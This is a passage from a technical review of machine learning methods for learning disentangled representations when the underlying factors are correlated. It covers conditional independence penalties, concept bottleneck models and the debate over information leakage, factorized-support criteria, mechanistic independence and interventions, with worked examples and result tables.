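$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x,y|z)\,\big\|\,p(x|z)\,p(y|z)\big)\Big].$$

Funke and colleagues give the example that countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head. Wealth largely explains the link, so most of the dependence disappears among equally rich countries. Their training objective therefore requires $I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0$ and $I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0$, where $z_i$ is the latent for concept $s_i$. If the concepts are height and foot length, the height latent should carry no information about the foot length latent among people of the same height, or among people with the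 same foot length.

In the worked example these two conditions leave almost no freedom. Write $z_1=ax_1+bx_2$ and $z_2=cx_1+dx_2$. Once the true height is known, the measured height still varies by 0.1, from noise, and the measured foot length by $0.36+0.1=0.46$, and these two remainders are independent. The conditions become

$$0.1\,ac+0.46\,bd=0,\qquad 0.46\,ac+0.1\,bd=0,$$

and the only solution is $ac=0$ and $bd=0$. Unless one latent is constant, each must therefore use a single measurement, and not the same one as the other. The labels settle which is which. Scaling each measurement by $1/1.1$ to allow for the noise then explains 90.9% of the variance whatever the correlation is. The matrix printed in the paper is the plain identity, without this scaling, which would give 90.0%.

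| Training objective | Explained in training (correlation 0.8) | Explained at test (correlation 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels and independence penalty | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels and conditional penalty | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The conditional penalty costs one percentage point while the correlation lasts and gains more than three when it disappears.

Neural networks have no such closed formula, so the method estimates the dependence by shuffling, as FactorVAE does, but within groups. An encoder turns each image into one block of latents per concept, and a linear classifier on each block predicts that concept's label. For each concept, the algorithm groups the images in a batch by their label for that concept. Within each group, it combines the concept's block from one image with all the other blocks from another. A second classifier, which also receives the label,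 is trained to tell these recombined sets from the originals. If it fails, the concept's block is independent of the other blocks among images with the same label. Funke and colleagues avoided VAEs because the VAE loss itself pushes all latents towards independence.

The method was tested on photos of celebrities' faces, sampled so that the labels "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8. Most men in the training set were smiling and most women were not. The table gives the error rates on held-out photos with the same correlation.

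| Training objective | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Labels and independence penalty | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Labels and conditional penalty | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

The conditional penalty halves the errors on men who are not smiling, but about doubles the errors on the common combinations. With all four groups weighted equally, the average error is 23% for labels only, 22% with the independence penalty and about 16% with the conditional penalty. The independence penalty makes the fewest errors on smiling women but more on the common combinations, as expected from the worked example.

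Those networks used five latents per concept. With one latent per concept, the disentanglement score DCI, measured on uncorrelated photos, was 0.46 for training on labels alone, 0.60 with the independence penalty and 0.81 with the conditional penalty. The conditional penalty also kept its advantage under changed correlations when Funke and colleagues cut the number of labels per concept from 10,260 to as few as 513.

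The method works only for concepts with discrete values, and the computation it requires grows with the number of concepts and values. A list of a thousand yes-or-no concepts would need two thousand groups, many of them nearly empty in any one batch. The larger limit is that someone must decide in advance which correlations a model should ignore. That decision is easy for sex and smiling, but the correlation between height and foot length is a stable fact about human bodies, and a model that ignores it loses useful evidence while the population stays the same. Funke and colleagues suggest comparing several training environments to find which correlations shift, but their own method still requires someone to make that decision first.

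### Correlations inside a concept

The conditional penalty assumes that the label captures everything a latent should record about its concept. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, show what happens when it doesn't. Suppose sensor data are labelled with the person's activity and identity. "Walking" covers both strolls and brisk walks, and one user mostly strolls while another mostly walks briskly. Pace is then correlated with identity even among recordings labelled "walking". Hu and Chen call this a *hidden correlation* and write it as $I(m_1;a_2\mid a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the activity, $a_2$ is the user, and $m_1$ is the *mode* of the activity, here strolling or walking briskly.

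A penalty conditional on "walking" then forces either the activity latents to drop pace or the identity latents to drop part of the identity. Losing pace matters because a network needs it to tell a brisk walk from running.

In one test, Hu and Chen used coloured digits labelled by colour and by whether the digit was even or odd. A network can only tell whether a digit is even by recognising which digit it is, so the digits are the modes. They trained on data with both ordinary and hidden correlations and tested with the correlations reversed. Plain supervision got 79.2% of the parities right, while the conditional penalty of Funke and colleagues got only 58.5%. On clothing photos, the scores were 77.8% and 61.8%. On three collections of human activity data, where the correlations arose naturally, the two methods were within a point of each other, and on data about machine faults the penalty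 did better, with 78.8% against 72.7%. The penalty therefore lowers accuracy substantially when hidden correlations are strong, as in the sets that Hu and Chen constructed, but little or not at all in the more natural ones.

The obvious fix is to condition on the mode instead of the label, but the modes are unlabelled. Hu and Chen find them by clustering the network's latents within each label. Errors in this clustering can reinforce themselves. If one cluster mixes strolls with brisk walks, the penalty erases the difference between them, so the next round of clustering is even less able to separate them. In their tests, a simple version that kept re-clustering during training mostly did worse than one that clustered only once.

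The remedy is to weight each recombined pair. Suppose a cluster's recordings are 12.5% strolls by user A, 37.5% strolls by user B, 37.5% brisk walks by A and 12.5% brisk walks by B. Shuffling would make each combination 25%. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 restore the original proportions, so the encoder no longer has to erase pace to match them. A small network learns these weights from whether the latents can still predict the label after a step of the penalty. Recordings whose weights differ probably come from different modes, so the weights indicate where to split the cluster. With these additions, the method reached 85.2% on the coloured digits and beat plain supervision on all seven data sets, by 10.3 points on average. It still depends on the clusters matching the distinctions that matter, and a concept such as "dog" can be subdivided in many more ways than parity can.

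### Concept bottleneck models

The most common way to train on concept labels is the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has two parts. A concept encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into one representation per named concept, which in the simplest version is a single number between 0 and 1. A label predictor $f$ then computes the final answer $y$, say the species of a bird, from those concept values alone. The training loss adds up the errors on both:

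$$\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c\big(g(x),\,c\big),$$

where $c$ contains the concept labels and $\lambda$ sets how much they count.

There are three ways to train it. *Joint* training minimises the whole sum at once. *Sequential* training fits the encoder first, then fits the predictor on the encoder's outputs. *Independent* training fits the predictor on the true concept labels, so the predictor first receives the encoder's outputs when the model is in use.

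This approach is attractive because people can check and correct the concepts. If the model has missed a bird's black wings, a user can set that latent to "present" and the predictor computes a new answer. In some versions the latent can take any value, so users have no natural number to enter. They usually use the 5th percentile of the latent's distribution for "absent" and the 95th for "present".

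### Leakage and how to measure it

A latent that predicts its concept correctly can still carry other information. Suppose the "dog" latent is 0.9 for every furry dog, 0.7 for every hairless one, and close to 0 for everything else. If we read it as yes or no, it is always right. In the photo collection, the true label "dog" carries 0.20 bits about "furry", but this latent carries 0.29. The extra 0.09 bits are *leakage*.

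Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ its representation in the model, and $Y$ the answer that the model should give. Leakage between concepts, and leakage from the task, occur when

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y).$$

Because being a dog is correlated with having fur, the definitions allow a "dog" latent to carry as much information about fur as the fact of being a dog does. Only information beyond that counts against the latent.

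*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage on a benchmark of artificial pictures for which the true rule is known. The pictures show two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents, which differ in body parts such as mouth, ears and feet. The measures follow the same idea, except that they assess leakage between concepts by comparing two predicted concepts. The paper tested the plain bottleneck model and three variants. Concept embedding models (CEM) represent each concept with a learned vector instead of one number, probabilistic models (ProbCBM) represent it with a bell curve, and energy-based models (ECBM) train concept detection and the final answer together.

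In a second test of the same question, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's answers about the concepts with the same answers rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change whether an answer is yes or no, so any loss of accuracy shows that the model was using something beyond the yes-or-no values.

| Architecture | Leakage from the task | Leakage between concepts | Change in accuracy after "correction" with own answers |
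|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run. The accuracy changes cover only the test-set robots that the benchmark's procedure selected for correction.

ECBM's score is almost zero because, until someone corrects a concept, the model computes its answer from the image and not from the concepts. Its concept values can therefore carry almost no surplus information about the answer without being clean. A low score is a good sign only if the model computes its answer from the concepts. The plain model's concept values do contain surplus information, but its accuracy doesn't depend on it.

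### Is leakage a fault?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage is a design flaw. Training requires the "dog" latent to predict "dog", but nothing in the loss stops it from encoding the rest of the image as well. To fix this, they add a penalty on $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information that latent $j$ contains about the image beyond the value of its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the latent towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Requiring a latent to contain only its concept is stricter than the condition Funke and colleagues use. Any such latent meets their condition, because it is independent of the other latents once the concept is known, but so does the height latent in the worked example, which also contains measurement noise.

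Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the latents reduce uncertainty about factors that are not on the concept list. On Shapes3D, the plain bottleneck removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which was irrelevant to the task, and 18.1% of the uncertainty about floor and wall colour, which were relevant. With the strongest penalty, both fell to zero, but task accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. The penalty had much less effect on photographs. On CUB's bird photos, the reduction in uncertainty about relevant factors fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. The researchers don't regard the lost accuracy as a drawback, since they say it reflects less reliance on information outside the concepts.

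Espinosa Zarlenga disputes this view and cites their paper among others. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, which means that $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is well above zero: the image contains information about the answer that the listed concepts lack. Nobody can tell a reptile from other animals reliably if "scales" is missing from the list. A model without leakage must then be inaccurate, and people will not use it. What matters, on this view, is whether the leakage is *benign*. Each representation should split into a part $\bar C_i$ that follows the concept, which is the part a correction changes, and a remainder $R_i$. Benign leakage requires

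$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

The first condition requires the remainders $R$ together to hold everything relevant that the list omits. The second requires the concept part to contribute as much to the answer as the true concept would, given all the others ($-i$ means every concept except $i$).

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term for the error that the model makes when every concept has its true value. The main experiment used 22 concepts for the bird photos and a model with 500 additional unlabelled latents. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the extra latents, and predicted the concepts almost equally well. It also improved when people supplied the true concepts. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3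 of their five latents with the largest weights, about as many as two training runs of the plain model share (4.5). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0, and several leaky architectures stopped responding to corrections. So a leaky model can still benefit from corrections, but only if its training prepares it for them.

The benchmark gives mixed evidence on this. One version of the robot task left out a relevant concept, "pointy feet", and listed six specific foot shapes instead. 40% of the test robots had feet that fitted none of the six. After perfect corrections, the plain bottleneck was right on 85.7% of all robots and CEM on 87.6%, compared with about 88% for an ordinary network without concepts. The leakier CEM did somewhat better than the plain model, as Espinosa Zarlenga would expect, but it did not make up for the missing concept. A classifier trained on robots with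 the unlisted feet could recover the foot shape from CEM's vectors with 99% accuracy, but one trained on the familiar feet got between 30% and 90%. The information had leaked into the vectors, but in a form that the label predictor, which had seen only familiar feet, could hardly use.

Corrections can also lower accuracy when a model depends on leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues trained bottleneck models on photos of 25 bird species. With human concept labels, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. With labels from an image-text model, the same corrections lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. The second model had learned to use the detectors' exact scores, and replacing them with true yes-or-no values removed the information it relied on.

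Part of the disagreement is about what a bottleneck is for. A model without leakage computes its answer only from the concepts, so the concepts account for the answer even if the list is incomplete and the answer is poor. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such a model cannot fully explain its predictions, but this seems to confuse explaining a prediction with making a good one. For an auditor who wants to know that no unnamed factor affected a decision, a model without leakage is worth some loss of accuracy, and adding 500 unlabelled latents would remove that assurance. For a doctor who wants a good second opinion that can be corrected, accuracy matters more.

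The two sides nearly agree about the "dog" latent itself. The best leaky model keeps its extra information in separate latents, and Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding a latent for whatever the concepts miss. Neither design needs the "dog" latent to encode anything except "dog". Both still have to prevent the unnamed latents from also encoding "dog", because correcting the named latent would not change that second copy.

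### Should correcting "dog" change "furry"?

Suppose a model gives a photo a low score for "dog" and a person corrects it. In the plain bottleneck, the "furry" latent keeps its value. Whether that is right depends first on what the person meant. If they want to know how the answer would differ if the animal were a dog and everything else stayed the same, "furry" should not change. If they are reporting that the photo shows a dog, the correction is also evidence that the animal is furry, since 90% of the dogs in the collection are furry, compared with 27.5% of everything else.

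How much that evidence should raise the probability of "furry" depends on the photo. If the photo is too dark to show anything, the probability should rise from 40% to 90%. If it clearly shows bare skin, which is 100 times as likely without fur as with it, the probability should rise only from 0.7% to 8%.

The same calculation works for height and foot length. Suppose a person supplies the exact height and the model estimates foot length, with or without the training correlation of 0.8. The table gives the share of variance explained.

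| Estimate of foot length | Noise 0.1, correlation holds | Noise 0.1, correlation gone | Noise 1, correlation holds | Noise 1, correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From its own measurement only | 90.9% | 90.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Using the corrected height as well | 92.2% | 86.1% | 73.5% | 4.3% |

The update makes little difference when the measurements are good. When they are poor, it helps a lot if the correlation still holds and does severe harm if it doesn't. Funke and colleagues leave the designer to decide which correlations to trust, so that decision has to be made again each time a person makes a correction.

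Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, count the assumption that concepts are independent among the five main limitations of bottleneck models. Several designs relax it, including some that arrange the concepts in a tree. Autoregressive bottleneck models, from Havasi and colleagues in 2022, predict the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts before it, so a correction can affect the later ones. Stochastic bottleneck models, from Vandenhirtz and colleagues in 2024, give the concept scores a joint bell curve. If two scores have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$, spreads $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, then setting the first to $v$ moves the second to

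$$\mu_2+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\,(v-\mu_1).$$

Almudévar and colleagues compared both designs with models that don't update the other concepts when a person corrects one. On CIFAR-10 (small photos of objects) and the bird photos, the plain bottleneck sometimes made more errors as people corrected more concepts, while the two updating designs improved. But their own model, which doesn't update correlated concepts, improved the most at low and medium penalty strengths. On a set of animal photos with little leakage, all the methods did about equally well.

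These results don't isolate the effect of updating, because both updating designs also block leakage by restricting what passes from the latents to the label predictor. Almudévar and colleagues credit that restriction for the gains. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether a correction to one concept spreads to the others, on clear and unclear images, with and without a change in the correlations.

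If a model spreads a correction to correlated concepts, it also spreads any mistake in that correction. In the robot benchmark, a simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections gave the plain bottleneck 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. In a model that updates correlated concepts, each wrong answer about knees would also have shifted every concept correlated with having them.

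## Assumptions that can replace independence

The conditional penalty replaces independence with a weaker condition, but it needs labels for every concept. Without labels, dropping the independence assumption doesn't help by itself, because the impossibility theorem shows that photos alone cannot identify the latents even when the factors are independent. To distinguish the right latents from their blends, a method needs further assumptions or different data. The assumptions can limit which combinations of factor values occur, how each factor changes the image, or both. The data can come from experiments in which someone has set one factor by hand.

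### Every combination can occur

The *support* of a distribution is the set of values that have any probability at all. Factors have *factorized support* if every combination of their separately possible values is possible, however rare:

$$S\big(p(z)\big)=S\big(p(z_1)\big)\times S\big(p(z_2)\big)\times\dots\times S\big(p(z_k)\big).$$

"Dog" and "furry" meet this condition because hairless dogs exist, even though they make up only 2% of the photos. The next section explains why "dog" and "animal" do not meet it.

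Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derived the condition from a causal model in which correlated factors share a hidden common cause but don't affect one another. If the common cause makes some values rarer without ruling any out, every combination remains possible. Roth and colleagues separately reached the same condition by looking for a weaker version of independence.

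Suppose height and foot length each run from 0 to 1 and every combination occurs. Plotted against each other, the photos fill a square. Using the sum and difference as axes instead turns the square by 45 degrees into a diamond. No photo has both the largest sum and the largest difference, because the sum is largest when both measurements are 1, and the difference is then 0. Such missing combinations show that the new latents are blends, however strong the correlation is. This works only because the ranges have limits. The bell curves in the earlier example give some probability to every point of the plane, before and after a rotation, so their support can't reveal a blend.

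### The Hausdorff distance

To turn this into something a network can minimise, Roth and colleagues use the *Hausdorff distance*. Here it measures how far the emptiest part of the grid of all combinations is from the nearest combination that occurs. For the diamond it is 0.5, and for the square it is 0. Their training criterion estimates it from one batch of photos and adds it up over pairs of latents:

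$$\hat d_H^{(2)}(Z)=\sum_{i<j}\;\max_{z\,\in\,Z_i\times Z_j}\;\Big[\min_{z'\in\,Z_{(i,j)}} d(z,z')\Big].$$

$Z_i$ is the set of values that latent $i$ takes in the batch, $Z_{(i,j)}$ is the set of value pairs that actual photos have, and $d$ is the ordinary distance.

Suppose two latents each take the values 0 and 1, so the grid has four points, and a batch has photos only at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Those two grid points are at distance 0 from the nearest photo, and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are at distance 1. The criterion is the largest of these distances, so it equals 1. Adding one photo at $(0,1)$ and one at $(1,0)$ lowers it to 0, even if the other two points have 499 photos each. The total correlation of the latents over those 1,000 photos is 0.68 nats, nearly the maximum for two yes-or-no variables.

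The frequencies stop mattering only when the criterion is computed over the whole collection. Roth and colleagues train on batches of 64 photos, and a batch drawn from the 1,000 would contain both rare photos only about 0.4% of the time. In almost all the remaining batches the criterion is 1, as if the missing combinations were impossible. Training therefore still penalizes the correct latents when a correlation is extreme.

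They sum over pairs of latents because the full grid is too large. With ten latents and 64 values each, it has about $10^{18}$ points, compared with 4,096 for one pair. In practice, 25 randomly chosen pairs were enough. Summing over pairs can miss gaps that involve three or more factors. For example, if a third yes-or-no factor is "yes" exactly when the first two differ, every pair of factors shows all four combinations, yet "yes, yes, yes" never occurs. The pairwise version still trained better than one that sampled 800,000 points from the full grid. With three correlated pairs of factors, their disentanglement scores were 48.0 and 40.9.

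Mapping every photo to the same point satisfies the criterion but is useless. Roth and colleagues prevent this by keeping the VAE's reconstruction error in the loss. The criterion can replace the VAE's divergence term or be added to a complete β-VAE.

### Gains and losses in 20,000 models

Roth and colleagues tested the criterion in the study whose β-VAE scores appeared earlier, using three image datasets, up to 14 correlation settings, and at least seven penalty strengths for each competing method. The band of common combinations had a width of $\sigma=0.1$ for separate pairs and $\sigma=0.2$ where one factor was correlated with all the others. In some cases, high values of one factor went with low values of the other. The table compares the median DCI scores (0 to 100) with the criterion to those of β-VAE.

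| Training images | β-VAE | Hausdorff criterion without the divergence term | β-VAE plus Hausdorff criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, no correlation | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| Shapes3D, one pair | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Shapes3D, two pairs | 55.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Shapes3D, three pairs | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Shapes3D, one factor with all others | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |
| dSprites, no correlation | 32.2 | 34.9 | 49.9 |
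| dSprites, one pair | 9.5 | 13.6 | 19.7 |
| MPI3D, no correlation | 25.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| MPI3D, one pair | 20.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

The last two columns agree on MPI3D because tuning set β to zero there, which leaves only the Hausdorff criterion and the reconstruction error. Roth and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 61%, but the gain calculated from their scores is 67% when one Shapes3D factor is correlated with all the others. On dSprites with one correlated pair, the score doubled, but only to 19.7 out of 100, which is still far from disentangled.

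Correlation still lowers scores substantially. With three correlated pairs, the Shapes3D score of β-VAE plus the criterion falls from 91.2 to 47.9, and even the best method in the main comparison, β-TCVAE plus the criterion, reaches only 51.6. The assumption of factorized support nominally holds in every setting, but at $\sigma=0.1$ a combination in the far corner is $e^{50}$ times rarer than one on the diagonal. Training drew about 19 million images, so the network almost certainly never saw such a combination, and the images it did see lacked factorized support.

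The criterion can also help pick out good runs, which the experiments of Locatello and colleagues showed had required labels. The Hausdorff distance can be computed without labels, and models with a lower distance on the training images tended to have better disentanglement scores on the test images. This link was weaker when the training correlations were strong, which is when a label-free guide would help most.

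Even a perfect score on the criterion doesn't guarantee the right latents. For example, rotating the middle of the square of heights and foot lengths while keeping its edges fixed gives latents that mix both factors and still fill the square. Roth and colleagues rely on the network's architecture to exclude such solutions, as the VAE methods do. Two later papers keep factorized support but drop the Hausdorff penalty. One adds a condition on how factors change the image, and the other trains on recombined images.

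### Factors that change different pixels

The stirred latents are visibly flawed because changing one alters both the person's height and their feet, and so changes unrelated pixels. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026) build a theory on this observation in *Mechanistic Independence*. They define factors by what they do to the image and ignore how often their values occur together.

Let $g$ be the process that turns factor values $s$ into an image, and let $g_n$ be the value of pixel $n$. The strictest of their criteria, Type D (for "disjoint"), requires for any two factors $s_i$ and $s_j$ that

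$$\frac{\partial g_n}{\partial s_i}\cdot\frac{\partial g_n}{\partial s_j}=0\qquad\text{for every pixel } n \text{ and every value of } s.$$

A product is zero only if one of its terms is, so no pixel can respond to both factors. A factor can also be a block of several numbers, such as one object's position and colour. The condition must then hold for every pair of directions of change, one from each block.

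The second requirement is that each factor be *irreducible*, meaning that it cannot at any point be divided into two parts that change separate pixels. Without this requirement, one of two unrelated lamps in the same block could be moved to another block, and it would be impossible to tell from the images which grouping was right.

If the true factors meet both requirements, the theorem guarantees that each block of a learned decoder encodes one true factor, provided the decoder can produce the same images, has the same number of latent blocks, and also lets no pixel respond to two blocks. The theorem doesn't determine the order of the blocks or how each block encodes its factor. The proof writes the true factors as a function of the learned latents. If two latent blocks both influenced one true factor, they would have to do so through separate pixels, because learned blocks never share a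 pixel. The factor would then divide into two independent parts, which would violate irreducibility.

The proof doesn't use probabilities, so the result holds for correlated factors. It also requires fewer combinations of factor values than factorized support does. Each factor must be able to vary a little from any point while the others stay fixed, and the set of possible combinations must be connected and have no holes. A narrow band around the diagonal meets these conditions, so the theory is better suited to the strongly correlated collections above, where only such a band appeared.

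Real images usually break the pixel condition. Matthes and colleagues point out that shadows, reflections, transparency and partly hidden objects all violate Type D. Named concepts face a more basic obstacle. A dog's size, colour and fur all change the same pixels, so Type D puts them into one block, where the latents may blend them freely. Shape and position, the pair behind the failures Montero and colleagues observed, also share a block. The criterion therefore identifies something closer to one block per object than one latent per concept.

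The other criteria tolerate some overlap. Type M lets two factors share pixels as long as neither affects all the pixels that the other does. Type S requires that the true factors give the table of derivatives with the fewest non-zero entries. For single-number factors, this holds if each shares fewer than half of its pixels with the others. A third family limits interaction between factors. Its simplest member requires the image to be a sum of contributions, one from each factor.

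Optimising Type S directly takes too much computation, so Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute penalty on synthetic data. For each output and each pair of blocks, they multiplied the sizes of the output's derivatives with respect to the two blocks, then penalised the sum of these products. They tried two, three and five blocks, two penalty strengths and five random starting points, with varying overlap between blocks. Small overlaps caused little trouble, but training got stuck in bad solutions more often as the overlap grew. The latents were drawn independently from a normal distribution, so the experiment did not test the theory's distinctive claim that correlation shouldn't matter.

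### Factors with perpendicular effects

The method of Simon and colleagues lets two factors change the same pixels, provided that their effects cancel out over the whole image:

$$\sum_n \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j}=0,$$

where $f$ maps latents to images. Geometrically, the two factors push the image in perpendicular directions. They regard this as part of what makes something a separate concept, more fundamental than statistical independence. Hair length and gender are distinct concepts, for instance, although they are correlated.

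Perpendicular effects are not enough on their own, as a two-pixel image shows. Each pixel displays one lamp, with brightness $s_1$ or $s_2$ between 0 and 1. The correct latents are the two brightnesses, and the blended latents are again their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$.

| Latents | Product of derivatives, left pixel | Product of derivatives, right pixel | Sum | Every combination occurs |
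|---|---|---|---|---|
| brightness of each lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| sum; difference | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no |

The Type D criterion rejects the blend because its products are not zero, but those products cancel, so the perpendicularity test accepts it. If we use the perpendicularity test, we can exclude the blend only by also assuming that the lamps are independent and evenly distributed.

Simon and colleagues call the model "underdetermined" in this situation and give a more extreme case, in which each latent is one coordinate of the data, so that $f$ changes nothing. The effects are perpendicular, and a flexible enough distribution over the latents fits any data perfectly, but the model reveals nothing about the data's structure. In another of their examples, the position of a ball on a field can be given by distances along two sides, or by an angle and a distance from one point. Both pairs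 of coordinates have perpendicular effects, and if any dependence between coordinates is allowed, they fit the data equally well.

They add factorized support, meaning here that all combinations of latent values within limited ranges can occur. On a rectangular field, this favours describing a position by its distances along the sides rather than by its angle and distance from a point, because the largest distances are possible only towards the far corners. On a quarter of a ring-shaped track, it favours angle and distance instead. The choice depends on which combinations can occur, not on how common they are. With both conditions and some technical ones, they prove that the factors are identifiable up to order and a separate rescaling of each. One technical condition applies to any two models that produce the same images. If the directions in which their latents change the image rotate relative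 to each other, the rotation must already be visible when one latent varies alone. This would be hard to check on real photos.

Experiments tested the theory on synthetic data with three, six or nine latents. The models were normalizing flows, networks that can be run backwards exactly and therefore give exact probabilities. Half the data sets had independent latents, and half had strongly dependent ones with every combination still possible. Of 720 models, those without the perpendicularity penalty fitted the data as well as those with it but consistently failed to recover the latents. With the penalty, recovery was often nearly perfect, and about as good for dependent latents as for independent ones.

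A further experiment suggests that the ordinary VAE owes some of its success to perpendicular effects. A VAE adds noise to each latent separately, and earlier theoretical work had shown that this favours such effects. Simon and colleagues replaced the noise with a more flexible kind that lacks this bias, but kept the independence pressure. Over ten runs, the average DCI score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. If independence were separating the factors, the scores should have stayed about the same. But both image sets have independent factors, so for correlated data the theory is still supported only by the synthetic tests.

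Many pairs of concepts don't have perpendicular effects. A lamp and a window that light the same wall both make its pixels brighter, so the products of their effects on each pixel add up instead of cancelling. People can still easily tell lamplight from daylight.

### Training on recombined images

Factorized support also suggests a direct test. If every combination is possible, then swapping one latent between two photos should give another realistic photo. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* trains on this test, in four steps:

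1. An encoder turns two images into ten latents each.
2. For each position, the method picks the latent from one of the two images at random.
3. A decoder turns the mixed latents into a new image.
4. Two losses assess the result. A separate image generator, trained on the same collection and then frozen, measures how realistic the image is. The encoder then processes the new image, and the second loss is high unless the latents it finds match the mixed ones better than they match those of other images.

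The matching loss prevents the decoder from producing realistic images that are unrelated to the latents. On Shapes3D with uncorrelated factors, DCI was 0.175 with reconstruction alone, 0.224 with reconstruction and the realism loss, 0.597 with reconstruction and the matching loss, and 0.887 with all three.

The researchers followed the settings of Roth and colleagues for correlated data. The FactorVAE score in the table measures how reliably the latent that changes least reveals which factor an experimenter held fixed.

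| Correlated pairs in Shapes3D | FactorVAE score | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.975 | 0.837 |
| one | 0.930 | 0.798 |
| two | 0.997 | 0.806 |
| three | 0.965 | 0.801 |

The 0.1 in the paper's phrase "0.1 correlation" is $\sigma$, the width of the band, not a correlation coefficient. For two continuous factors between 0 and 1, the formula gives a correlation coefficient of about 0.94 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.77 at $\sigma=0.2$. So the test was severe, and the result is more impressive than the paper's wording implies.

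A DCI of 0.80 is a large improvement over the 51.6 out of 100 that β-TCVAE with the Hausdorff criterion reached on three pairs, although the two studies used very different networks.

It is also unclear why the method works so well. The researchers argue that recombination doesn't penalise correlations, but the realism loss comes from a generator trained on correlated images. When a swap separates two correlated factors, their values differ by more than 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale in about half of the new combinations. In the training images, such a combination is at most about 1% as common as one where the values are equal. A generator that had learned those frequencies exactly would therefore assign low likelihood to images made by recombining the correct latents. Perhaps the generator learned what floors, walls and objects look like separately and treated unfamiliar combinations of them as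 realistic. The researchers cite earlier evidence that such generators can combine concepts in new ways. That ability may be weaker on photographs, where factors interact more.

The method has no theoretical guarantee, and the designer has to choose the rule for mixing latents, which requires already knowing what kind of factors to look for. Under the rule for properties such as colour, each latent keeps its position in the list, while the rule for objects lets latents move to any position. Using the object rule on properties cut the DCI score on Shapes3D from 0.887 to 0.127.

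### Setting one factor from outside

An *intervention* sets a factor to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Matthes and colleagues cite nine papers from 2020 to 2025 that use interventions to make latents identifiable. The height example shows how little interventional data needs to contain.

Suppose a model has learned the sum and difference latents $u=(c_1+c_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(c_1-c_2)/\sqrt2$, and a simulator makes pictures of people who all have average height, $c_1=0$, but different foot lengths, $c_2$. In these pictures $u=c_2/\sqrt2$ and $v=-c_2/\sqrt2$, so any combination $au+bv$ equals $(a-b)\,c_2/\sqrt2$ and stays constant only if $a=b$. The only constant direction is therefore $u+v=\sqrt2\,c_1$, which must be height. Finding it requires no height labels, only the knowledge that everyone pictured has the same height.

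This argument assumes that the latents are linear blends. Without that assumption, one fixed height is not enough, since a latent such as $c_1(1+c_2^2)$ is zero whenever $c_1$ is, even though it also depends on $c_2$. Collections at many different fixed heights are enough to identify height, because a latent that stays constant within each of them can depend only on height. These collections don't determine the other latent, which could be foot length or foot length relative to height, so each factor needs its own intervention.

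Interventions can also reveal which factor influences which. Suppose height affects foot length, so that people one standard deviation taller have feet 0.8 standard deviations longer on average. Changing height would change foot length, but changing foot length would not change height. If both follow bell curves, the data look the same in either direction of influence until someone intervenes. Simon and colleagues leave the causal order for a later step, where a few interventions could determine it. They call their assumption that all combinations occur a "non-causal analog of interventions", but it gives less information because the photos don't record which factor someone held fixed.

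A good intervention holds exactly one factor constant. If someone photographs shaved dogs in a single studio, both fur and lighting are constant, and a latent that blends the two passes the test as easily as a latent for fur alone. Simulators and robots make such interventions easy, but for a property such as a person's sex they may be as hard to obtain as the image pairs that Träuble and colleagues used.

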